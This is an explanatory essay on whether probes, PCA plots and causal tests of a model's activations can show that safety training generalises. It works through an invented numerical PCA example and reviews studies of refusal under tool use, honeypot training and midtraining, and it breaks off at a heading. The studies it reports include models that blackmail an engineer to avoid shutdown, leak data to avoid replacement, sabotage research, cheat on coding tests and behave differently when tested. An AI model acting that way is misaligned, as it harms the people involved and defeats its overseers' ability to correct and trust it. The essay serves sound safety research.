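# Can a model's internals show that safety training generalises? Probes, principal-component plots and causal tests

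## The inference from changed internals to safe behaviour

A safety intervention is any change that developers make to an AI model, usually a large language model, to make it behave more safely. Researchers often compare the numbers the model computes internally before and after the intervention, find that they differ, and conclude that the safe behaviour will probably hold on inputs unlike those used in training. This conclusion depends on the measurement and on some assumptions about how the model works, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

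Safety interventions include refusal training, which gives a model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several others, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards goals such as being helpful and harmless, and machine unlearning, which suppresses a dangerous capability such as knowledge of biohazards. Some developers also train models on documents about good conduct. All of these methods use a limited set of inputs. The training distribution is the kinds of input used and how often each occurs. An input that differs from it systematically, in language, format, topic or stakes, is out of distribution. A generalisation claim is the claim that the safe behaviour will hold on some stated set of out-of-distribution inputs. Such claims need an argument because, as Slutzky, Slor and colleagues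 note in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), safe behaviour often fails to carry over to new tasks even when the ability to do them does.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, using only chat conversations in English. The developer then wants to use the model as an agent, with tools for sending email, moving money or editing records, and claims that it will refuse harmful steps there too. Agent work is out of distribution for this training because the input now contains tool descriptions, and the dangerous output is a command that another program will execute instead of a paragraph of advice.

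### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long, called a hidden activation. The model's representation of information about the input is the way that information is laid out in these vectors. If harmful requests tend to produce vectors in one region and harmless requests tend to produce vectors in another, the model represents harmfulness, or at least something correlated with it.

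A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden activations. A researcher runs labelled requests through the model, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum of them that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Instead of fitting weights, the researcher can subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a direction, then score a new request by how far its activation lies along that direction. Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On its own, a good probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings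 of models.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and a PCA plot shows each vector as a dot positioned along the first two or three of them. Barez and colleagues trace the technique's use in this field to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the hidden states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. In safety research the dots usually represent requests, coloured by whether they are harmful. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) used such plots to study how a model's internals change when a safety prompt, an instruction to behave safely, accompanies the user's request. The safety prompt moved harmful and harmless queries in similar directions, without noticeably increasing the separation between them. Other researchers use the plots to compare training methods.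 *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) ran the same 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts through each version of a model, recorded the final layer's activation at the last token, and compared how each method had altered the layout.

Probes and plots describe a model's activations without changing them. In a causal intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model is running and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes part of the activation, patching replaces it with a value recorded on another input, and steering adds something to it. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a certain direction is removed, that direction contributed to the refusals, at least on those requests. But Barez and colleagues consider it a much weaker claim to say that an intervention changes a behaviour than to say precisely which mechanism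 produces it.

### Why anyone wants internal evidence

The obvious way to check whether safety training generalises is to test the model's behaviour, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand can form 10^60 different sequences, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the meaningful ones still far outnumber the examples in any test set. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write that behavioural testing "usually cannot be comprehensive" for this reason and because deployment conditions shift. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that can happen, as Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts it. Models can also recognise some tests and act differently in them, which makes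 the results less reliable.

A deeper reason to examine internals is that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts, as Lee, Liu and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). In the running example, one model might refuse because it detects that a request would hurt somebody, and another because it has learned the typical phrasing of harmful chat messages. Both would pass a chat test, but only the first has much chance of refusing when the harm lies in the recipient field of a bank transfer. If researchers could tell the two apart by their internals, they would learn something about how each model would behave in agent work before it had done any.

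This hope rests on the assumption, which Huang and colleagues state and describe as common, that a model will succeed at a generalisation task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task, provided one exists. For someone who accepts this, finding the right mechanism is as good as testing the model on every input. But few studies of safety interventions find a mechanism. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports a typical result, that safety training makes the activations of safe and unsafe samples form separate clusters, which are further apart with better training methods. It takes several more steps to infer deeper safety from wider separation, though the inference is natural.

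Some people doubt that the steps can be made at all. *Position* (2026), which defends behavioural tests, grants that analysing a model's internals can support strong claims about causes within the system, but says that such findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that generalise across settings. Barez and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to this kind of analysis, say that the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is "largely untested".

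### The argument in three premises

Written out, the inference from changed internals to safe behaviour has three premises, each of which deserves a name.

1. **Change.** The measurement shows that the intervention really changed how the model represents something relevant to safety.
2. **Use.** The model uses that representation to produce the safe behaviour.
3. **Transfer.** The model will compute the representation, and use it, in the same way on out-of-distribution inputs.

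Therefore the safe behaviour generalises to those inputs.

In the running example, change would mean that refusal training gave the model a new or sharper representation of harmfulness. Use would mean that this representation is what makes the model refuse in chat. Transfer would mean that a harmful step in an agent's task activates the same representation, and that this again leads the model to refuse. The conclusion follows only if this last premise is read strongly. An agent's input contains many things that chat lacks, and some of them push the model towards acting, so "in the same way" must also mean that none of them outweighs the signal to refuse.

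The conclusion can still be true if the premise is false. The agent may refuse harmful steps for reasons nobody has looked into, but the developer can no longer cite the internal measurement as a reason to expect those refusals.

### How each premise can fail while the others hold

Refusal training may leave a model's representation of harm unchanged, even if the model uses that representation and its refusals transfer from chat to agent work. The model may have already learned from ordinary text to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and training might simply connect that existing representation to refusal. Activations would still look different after training because the model had also learned a stock style of reply, and a researcher looking at a plot could mistake the new style for a new grasp of harm. The prediction that the model would behave safely as an agent would be correct,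 but the plot would show only the change in style and so would not support it.

Measurements meant to detect harm can pick up sentence structure instead. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested cleaned versions of malicious prompts, which kept the structure but had a harmless meaning. If the activations had mainly reflected harm, the cleaned prompts should have landed near the benign ones. On PCA plots for three models, they landed with the malicious ones, which suggests that the apparent representation of harm was largely one of sentence structure. Length could also confound the results, especially when short chat messages are compared with long agent prompts. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length by padding chat prompts to about the length of agent prompts. On Llama 3.1-8B, a direction taken from chat separated harmful from benign requests with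 an AUC of 0.927 on normal chat prompts, 0.916 on padded ones and 0.740 on agent prompts, so length alone cannot account for much of the drop.

The use premise can also fail on its own. Suppose training creates a real representation of harm that is also present in agent work, but in both settings the model uses it only to choose the tone of its answers. The refusals come from a cruder mechanism that reacts to certain phrases. A probe would score well in both settings, but the model would not refuse a harmful step described in neutral technical wording, and this would surprise the developer.

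No experiment has found a case as clean as that, but Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report a similar one in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five models the same requests as plain chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 per cent, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call. In each model they computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts, and low activation along it predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). To test whether the direction controls refusal, they patched the activation in the agent runs back to its value in the matching chat run. This reversed only 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth it reversed 90 per cent, nearly always because the model then made no call at all. Removing the direction in chat even made two of the models refuse more often. Refusal may also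 depend on directions or layers that the patch did not touch, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the result does not prove that the models ignore what the direction measures. But it does mean that a direction can predict behaviour well without explaining much of what causes it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, report a stronger example in small models trained on strings of brackets, where some of the internal patterns that predicted a rule worked against it.

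The running example looks weakest on the transfer premise, which can fail in two separate ways. One is that the model may not compute the representation properly on the new inputs. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, AUC fell from 0.927 to 0.740, and refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 58 per cent in chat to 3 per cent in agent work. Much of the problem came from the format of the tool descriptions. When the researchers rewrote these from structured code into plain text with the same content, the AUC rose to 0.885. Lee and colleagues cite a related case, in which a "refusal" feature identified on chat-formatted data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

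Alternatively, the representation can survive but have less effect on what the model does. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and with an instruction to act through tools. Refusal fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points; Llama 3.1-8B went from refusing 94 per cent to refusing about 10. Yet a harm direction computed from the conversations still separated harmful from benign requests in the tool setting, with AUCs from 0.758 to 0.913. The threshold for refusal had risen, so the models needed a considerably higher reading along the harm direction before they refused in the tool setting. At equal readings, they refused less often with tools than in conversation, and the gap was widest for the requests that read as least harmful. The representation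 had also changed somewhat, since the harm direction computed in the tool setting pointed a slightly different way from the one computed in conversation. Still, a developer who trained a probe on chat and checked it on agent inputs would have got a reassuring result from a model that had largely stopped refusing.

These three studies of tool use examined finished models. None compared a model before and after a safety intervention, so they provide evidence about use and transfer but not about the change premise. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of training the gap comes from.

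### Showing, supporting and ruling out

Much of the disagreement about internal evidence comes from using "shows", "supports" and "rules out" loosely. Evidence shows a claim when the claim is very unlikely to be false given that evidence. It supports a claim when it makes the claim more likely. It rules out a possibility when the evidence and the possibility cannot both be true. Internal evidence may do any one of these without the others, and often does so for a claim that is similar to the one people care about but not the same.

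A probe with an AUC of 0.927 on new chat requests shows that something closely tied to harmfulness can be read from the model's activations in chat. This lends some support to the claim that the model refuses because of harmfulness, and less to the claim that it will refuse as an agent. The model might still ignore the information. In the tool setting, the harm readings rule out one explanation of the missing refusals, that tools erase the information about harm, but they don't support the claim that the model will refuse. Low activation along the refusal direction supports a warning that a particular run is about to go wrong, which would be useful for monitoring whether or not the low activation is the cause.

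A single unsafe transfer in a behavioural test refutes the claim that the agent always refuses, regardless of any internal measurement. A thousand safe runs support the claim but do not prove it, and Singapore AISI judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behaviour.

The models that Gupta and colleagues tested suggest that internal evidence cannot reliably fill that gap, because refusal can fail even when the representation looks undisturbed. In Llama 3.1-70B, average activation along the refusal direction was practically the same with tools as without, yet the model still made unsafe calls on 23 per cent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. Of the five models, Command-R-7B had the statistically clearest drop in activation but the lowest rate of such failures, about 10 per cent, partly because it seldom called a tool.

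## What it means for safety training to generalise

A claim that safety training generalises concerns a particular intervention, a behaviour and a set of inputs, D. An exact claim specifies what D contains, how often each kind of input occurs in it, and which behaviour is counted, such as carrying out a harmful request. The model shows that behaviour in a share r₀(D) of runs on D without the intervention, and in a share r₁(D) with it. The intervention generalises to D if r₁(D) is lower than r₀(D) by a margin fixed in advance. A stricter definition also requires r₁(D) to be below some ceiling, perhaps one run in a thousand.

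The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one, researchers trained a model on documents about good conduct and stories of well-behaved AIs, then put it in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, a large improvement, but the model still blackmailed the engineer in about one run in five.

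The claim that "the training generalises" is neither true nor false until someone specifies D. For example, refusal training in English chat may well generalise to later English chats but not to agent work. Two researchers could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the training "generalises", and more experiments would not settle the disagreement.

D should also include inputs on which the behaviour would be out of place. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain good traits, such as asking for clarification when a question was too vague. An early version learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", although every training example had looked reasonable on its own. Similarly, a model that refused every request would pass any safety test made up only of harmful requests.

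### Kinds of shift

The easiest test uses new inputs from the same process that produced the training inputs. For the refusal-trained model, these would be English chat requests that it has not seen before. They are in distribution, so success on them shows little more than that the model did not memorise its examples.

A change of surface form alters the language, wording, layout or names in a prompt, but not the task or the ethics. Such a change can still affect a model's behaviour a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Their explanation is that safety training had linked good behaviour to the Claude character, and that under another name the model relied on what it had learned about AIs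 from ordinary text, including science fiction.

In a change of task, the model has to do a different kind of thing, as when a chat model starts to use tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap between chat and tool use was largely responsible for the blackmail they saw in the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the safety training for those models was chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

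The stakes can change too. In the blackmail scenario the model has a goal, and behaving well means accepting a shutdown that will stop it from pursuing that goal. Advising a user against blackmail involves no such sacrifice. Since the stakes usually change together with the task, either change could cause a failure in agent work, and few studies separate them. Google DeepMind, which trained on single-turn advice, at least listed for each of four tests whether the conversation had several turns, whether the model used tools, and the main difference from training. One test, in which the model plays therapist to a client with escalating delusions, adds turns and pressure but no tools. The blackmail-style test adds turns, tools and a threat to the model's autonomy.

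Persistence under further training is a separate question, because the model changes while the inputs may stay the same. Developers usually go on to train a model for other purposes after safety training, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, which sometimes brings back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. A claim of persistence therefore has to specify the further training as well as the inputs. Researchers also say that a method generalises when it works on other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. They report that the best fixes carried over both to new inputs (a held-out benchmark and audits with many turns) and to other models up to 4.7 times larger.

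Each kind of shift comes in degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only slightly out of distribution, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is far out of distribution. By this analogy, most safety evaluations are like the new fork of a familiar design, while training a chatbot and hoping that it will be fit to run the world is like the wooden one.

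### Training on the test and training far from it

The main experiment by Kutasov and colleagues shows why the choice of set matters. Their test consisted of three honeypots, fictional dilemmas that give a model a chance to misbehave by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained the model on those. This helped surprisingly little. Improving the responses worked much better. While generating them, they added an instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, then deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from responses that explained why the bad action was wrong.

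They then built a training set that looked quite different from the test. In this "difficult advice" set, a user faces the dilemma and asks for help, and the model gives thoughtful advice but has no decision of its own to make.

| Training set | Tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
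| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the honeypot test. But the researchers also ran automated audits, which they had held out from training and which cover a much wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the honeypot test did not reduce misconduct in these audits. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. Released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on synthetic honeypots.

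So training on scenarios like the test generalised to the honeypots but not to the audits. It also made the honeypots unreliable as a measure, because a low score no longer meant the same thing. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

The advice data had better responses as well as being less like the test, so their results don't show that training data work better the less they resemble the test. In the last step of preparation, Claude rewrote each response after being given the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, misconduct on the honeypots was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The advantage of training on data unlike the test is that good results then give some reason to expect good conduct on other unfamiliar inputs, which good results after training on near-copies of the test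 do not.

### Identical training, different generalisation

Fine-tuning data alone do not determine how a model will behave elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B. They gave each copy midtraining, an extra stage between the initial training on general text and the later fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The midtraining documents discussed a spec, a statement of how the model should behave. One copy's spec explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other's explained it by their association with America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

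The two copies diverged on subjects that the fine-tuning had not covered. The first preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. A preference for cream cheese over Brie is compatible with both values, and with having no values beyond cheese, so the chats could not determine which value, if any, the model would apply to other subjects. A claim about generalisation therefore has to treat the starting model as part of the intervention. A developer who applies an old safety dataset to a new base model cannot assume that the old results on D still hold.

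The same method also helped safety training on chat generalise to agent work. Li and colleagues midtrained two Qwen models on a spec about self-preservation and goal protection, then fine-tuned them on simple single-turn conversations. In the test, each model managed a company's email, learned that the company might replace it, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the midtraining, reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent respectively, although with far more data this simpler method did as well on Qwen3-32B.

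These results are impressive evidence that the training generalises to a new task, but weaker evidence for a new topic, because the spec had already discussed the temptation used in the test, including how fear of termination can distort judgement.

### An effect that faded with distance

Midtraining does not always generalise so well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, depicting AIs that choose the right action in fictional scenarios. A second copy trained on the same number of documents depicting AIs that choose the wrong action. A third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have obscured the differences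 between them.

OpenAI tested the copies on material that was progressively less similar to the documents. The most similar test used the multiple-choice questions from which other researchers had developed the documents. The copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs doing best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs doing worst. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

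The differences between the good-AI and bad-AI copies mostly disappeared in chat, where the two scored about the same on five of seven tests. The good-AI copy did better on the blackmail test, but the bad-AI copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On tests of agent work, including tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

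On every chat test, the good-AI and bad-AI copies both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents, and on two tests they did substantially better. Without the bad-AI copy, this improvement would have looked like good examples carrying over to chat. But documents about misbehaving AIs produced much of the same benefit, so the content of the examples is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made alignment more salient to the model.

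This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because the training differed. Their documents explained the principles the model itself should follow, and they added fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI used stories and reports about fictional AIs and added only capabilities training. OpenAI also says that other documents, or more of them, might work better. The claim that "midtraining generalises" also needs more detail before anyone can check it.

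### What carried over

Another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, obtained much broader transfer with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), they replaced 5 per cent of a normal training mixture with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the normal mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

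On fresh samples of the same kind, the score for these traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The team then used 53 tests that other people had built, or that OpenAI had built for other purposes, covering deception, scheming, health and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

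The training set was so broad that some of the tests might have resembled it. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained a version whose extra conversations were all about health, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It improved on 17. The largest change they single out was on coding problems that a model can only pass by cheating, where its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Declining to rig a software test looks very different from talking honestly about medicine, so this is a real change of task.

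The paper also addresses other explanations for the improvement. When the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, so exposure to the topics was not enough without the reward. The trait-trained model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9 per cent of cases, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model), but it still scored better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only cases in which neither model refused. The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, where this is less likely, it scored better on 14, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

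Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that how far out of distribution the inputs were is debatable. A coding test and a medical conversation may both depend on one underlying tendency to be honest, in which case the inputs differed in topic and format but were similar in the respect that mattered. The team regards this as part of its hypothesis that good behaviour across many tests depends on a few general traits. It is also a reason not to judge distance by topic and format alone.

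### Surviving further training

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the later training rewarded success in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and the damage from documents about bad AIs tended to disappear. It would be rash to draw a general conclusion about whether early training lasts, since the later training rewarded different behaviour in each experiment.

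In a harsher test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Such training can make a model misbehave well beyond medicine, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The gap is large, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made good behaviour just as hard to train away.

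### The results that internal evidence has to match

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes above, each of which holds for particular inputs. Lindsey also lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as a task for interpretability, which is the use of internal evidence at issue here.

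The training studies all base their conclusions on behaviour and supply almost no evidence about models' internals. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the test scores of a range of OpenAI models, not on their activations. The first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, more than chance would produce, which suggests that different alignment tests partly measure the same thing. Li and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their results, including why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content.

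A Google DeepMind team came closest to looking inside its models when it asked them open questions, such as which values matter most. Early midtrained models had learned about the intended traits and named more of them than before, but did not reliably show them in conversation. A probe for those traits might well have given an encouraging result at that stage, although nobody tried one.

Internal evidence is supposed to predict behaviour on a named set of inputs, so the model's actual behaviour on those inputs is the ground truth for judging it, though no set of tests covers everything. In one demanding case, the model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the honeypots and the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had practically the same honeypot score but different audit results. A useful internal measurement would have to show, before anyone ran the audits, which of the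 two would do better on them.

OpenAI's good-AI and bad-AI copies answered questions about fictional AIs differently, so their activations on those questions must have differed somewhere. But they behaved about equally well as agents. A researcher who found that internal difference and predicted from it that the copies would act differently with tools would have been wrong.

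## What a principal-component plot shows and what it hides

A researcher who wanted to see how OpenAI's two copies differed internally would probably begin with PCA, because it is quick and reduces thousands of numbers per prompt to a picture. The picture shows variance, which is how widely the activations spread in a given direction. Most misreadings of these plots come from forgetting that a direction with large variance can have little effect on the model's behaviour, and one with small variance can have a large effect.

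### How the plot is made

The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt. They then run n prompts through the model and record one activation for each, labelled x₁ to xₙ. In Llama 2 7B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

1. **Centre them.** Compute the average activation μ and subtract it from each one, which gives zᵢ = xᵢ − μ.
2. **Form the covariance matrix**, C = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ. It has one row and one column for each coordinate. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the others measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
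3. **Find the directions of greatest variance.** Along a direction u of length 1, the activations have variance uᵀCu. The first principal component is the u that makes this as large as possible. At the maximum, no small rotation of u can increase the variance, which requires Cu to point along u, so that Cu = λu for some number λ. Such a u is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on.
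4. **Project.** Each prompt becomes a dot with coordinates u₁·zᵢ and u₂·zᵢ.
5. **Report the share of variance kept.** For two components this is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

None of these steps uses information about which prompts are harmful. A strength of the method is that the researcher adds the colours afterwards, so shuffling the labels would mix the colours but leave the dots where they were. A linear probe, by contrast, is fitted to the labels, and with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts, it can separate the prompts even when the labels are random. So when harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters on a PCA plot, harmfulness, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation in those activations.

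The projection cannot create a gap between groups of activations. Two dots are never further apart in the plot than the activations they represent are in the full space, and if a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a flat boundary separates them in the full space. But groups that overlap on two components may be completely separate on a third, so an overlap is much weaker evidence that groups are mixed than a gap is that they are separate.

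Labels can still influence the result indirectly, for example when a researcher plots thirty layers and publishes the one where the labelled groups separate best.

### An invented example

Suppose a model's activations vary along only three separate, uncorrelated axes. Prompt length has variance 9, language has variance 4 and harmfulness has variance 1. Half the prompts are harmful and sit at +1 on the harmfulness axis, while the others sit at −1.

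The first two components, length and language, account for 13 of the total variance of 14, or about 93 per cent. Harmful and harmless prompts mix completely on the plot. The plot leaves out the harmfulness coordinate, which is in the remaining 7 per cent and is the only thing the researcher wanted to know about. That coordinate classifies every prompt correctly, so a probe that read it would have an AUC of 1.

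Now suppose that safety training raises every activation's value on a fourth axis from 0 to 8, whatever the prompt. The researcher pools equal numbers of activations from before and after training and fits one PCA to them. Half of the values on the fourth axis are 0 and half are 8, so the mean is 4. Every value is 4 away from the mean, so the variance is 16.

| Axis | Variance before training | Variance with both models pooled |
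|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 9 |
| Language | 4 | 4 |
| Harmfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Shift from training | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 30 |
| Kept by two components | 13 (93%) | 25 (83%) |

The shift becomes the first component, and the plot shows two clean clusters, one for each model. Every prompt has moved by the same amount, so the distances between prompts are unchanged, even though the plot makes it look as if training has transformed how the model represents them. The harmful prompts are still exactly 2 away from the harmless ones. The shift might come from a new caution about harm, a stock style of reply or the format of the training data, and the plot would look the same in each case. Sham fine-tuning, which matches the safety training in amount and format but has no safety content, might produce a shift just as large.

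The safety prompts in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* likewise shifted harmful and harmless queries together. Adding the same vector to every activation can still steer a model, and the right vector makes it refuse everything. But the size of the shift does not show whether it has such an effect.

The plot can also hide the change the developer hoped for. Suppose training had tripled the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, from 2 to 6. The variance on that axis would rise from 1 to 9 in the trained model, and would be 5 with both models pooled. Harmfulness would still come third, behind the shift and length, so the two-component plot would look the same.

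### Choices that change the picture

In the example, if the researcher centres each model's activations separately, the shift of 8 disappears and the two models coincide on the plot. Separate centring is useful for checking whether the prompts are arranged differently within each model, and joint centring for checking whether the whole cloud has moved. Without centring, the first component tends to point from zero towards the average activation, so it mostly reflects what all the prompts have in common.

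Fitting a separate PCA to each model gives each plot its own axes, so a cluster that appears to move left between plots may not have moved. Even if both analyses find the same direction, one plot may be flipped along that axis, because u and −u are equally good solutions.

The variance a shift adds also depends on the share of dots that come from the trained model. If that share is p, a shift of size δ adds p(1−p)δ². With equal numbers of dots from each model, this is δ²/4, which gives the 16. If only a tenth of the dots came from the trained model, the shift would add 5.76, and length would be the first component again.

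The choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion. If the researcher in the example used only English prompts, language would not vary and harmfulness would become the second component. Harmful and harmless prompts would then separate perfectly, even though the model had not changed. If the harmful prompts all happened to be longer, the colours would separate along the length axis, and the researcher could easily mistake a representation of length for one of harm. *False Sense of Security* found a similar confusion between sentence structure and harm.

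A plot also depends on which layer it shows. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) plotted prompts that expressed positive or negative emotion in four models of different sizes. At the third layer, the two kinds of prompt were mixed in every model. At the last layer, they formed distinct clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 numbers per activation, but still overlapped heavily in the two smaller models. Someone who looked only at the third layer would have concluded that none of the models separated the two kinds of prompt.

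The token position affects what the activation can contain. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the request but generated nothing. At the first token of the reply, it may have begun to refuse or call a tool, so a separation in the plot at that position can reflect a decision already made.

### Distance as a measure of influence

Fine-tuning a model for a task such as mathematics or translation can weaken its refusals, so developers often mix in some safety examples. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose these examples. It uses the model's hidden activations to judge how clearly an answer refuses, and favours harmful requests for which the reference answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own.

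The researchers tested DataRx on three models and seven tasks, with one safety example for every hundred task examples, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the tasks alone, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 20 per cent of the time on average. Adding random examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset raised the rate to 59 per cent, while adding examples chosen by DataRx lowered it to 14 per cent. For Mistral 7B, which was much less safe to begin with, the rate was 62 per cent with the chosen examples and 88 per cent with random ones.

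Zhang and colleagues then used PCA to examine what the examples did inside the models. They fine-tuned each model once on the highest-ranked examples and once on the lowest-ranked, ran harmful prompts through it, and projected the activations onto two components. They then measured the distance between the centre of the original model's points and the centre of the fine-tuned model's. The distance was generally larger for the highest-ranked examples. They took this as a sign that these examples may influence the model's internal representation more.

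In the invented example, this distance would be 8 even though the representation of harmfulness had not changed. A distance between centres also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish training that makes a model safer from training that makes it less safe, as training on the random BeaverTails examples did. The larger distance may instead reflect how uniform the training answers were. The highest-ranked reference answers were usually short refusals, while the lowest-ranked included some longer answers and at least one that helped with the harmful request. Training on short refusals may move activations further because all the examples push the model towards the same stock reply.

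Including harmless prompts would have made the plot more informative. In a separate test on models fine-tuned for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that improvements in safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. If harmless prompts had moved as far as harmful ones in the plot, that would have suggested a general drift towards refusing, whereas if they had not moved, the case for a change specific to harm would have been stronger.

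The DataRx paper justifies using PCA on the grounds that large changes to a model's weights may barely affect its output, while small ones can shift its activations a great deal. This is a good reason not to rely on the weights, but activations can also shift a great deal with little effect on the output, so they call for the same caution. The evidence that DataRx works is the fall in unsafe answers.

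### Separation as "mechanistic evidence"

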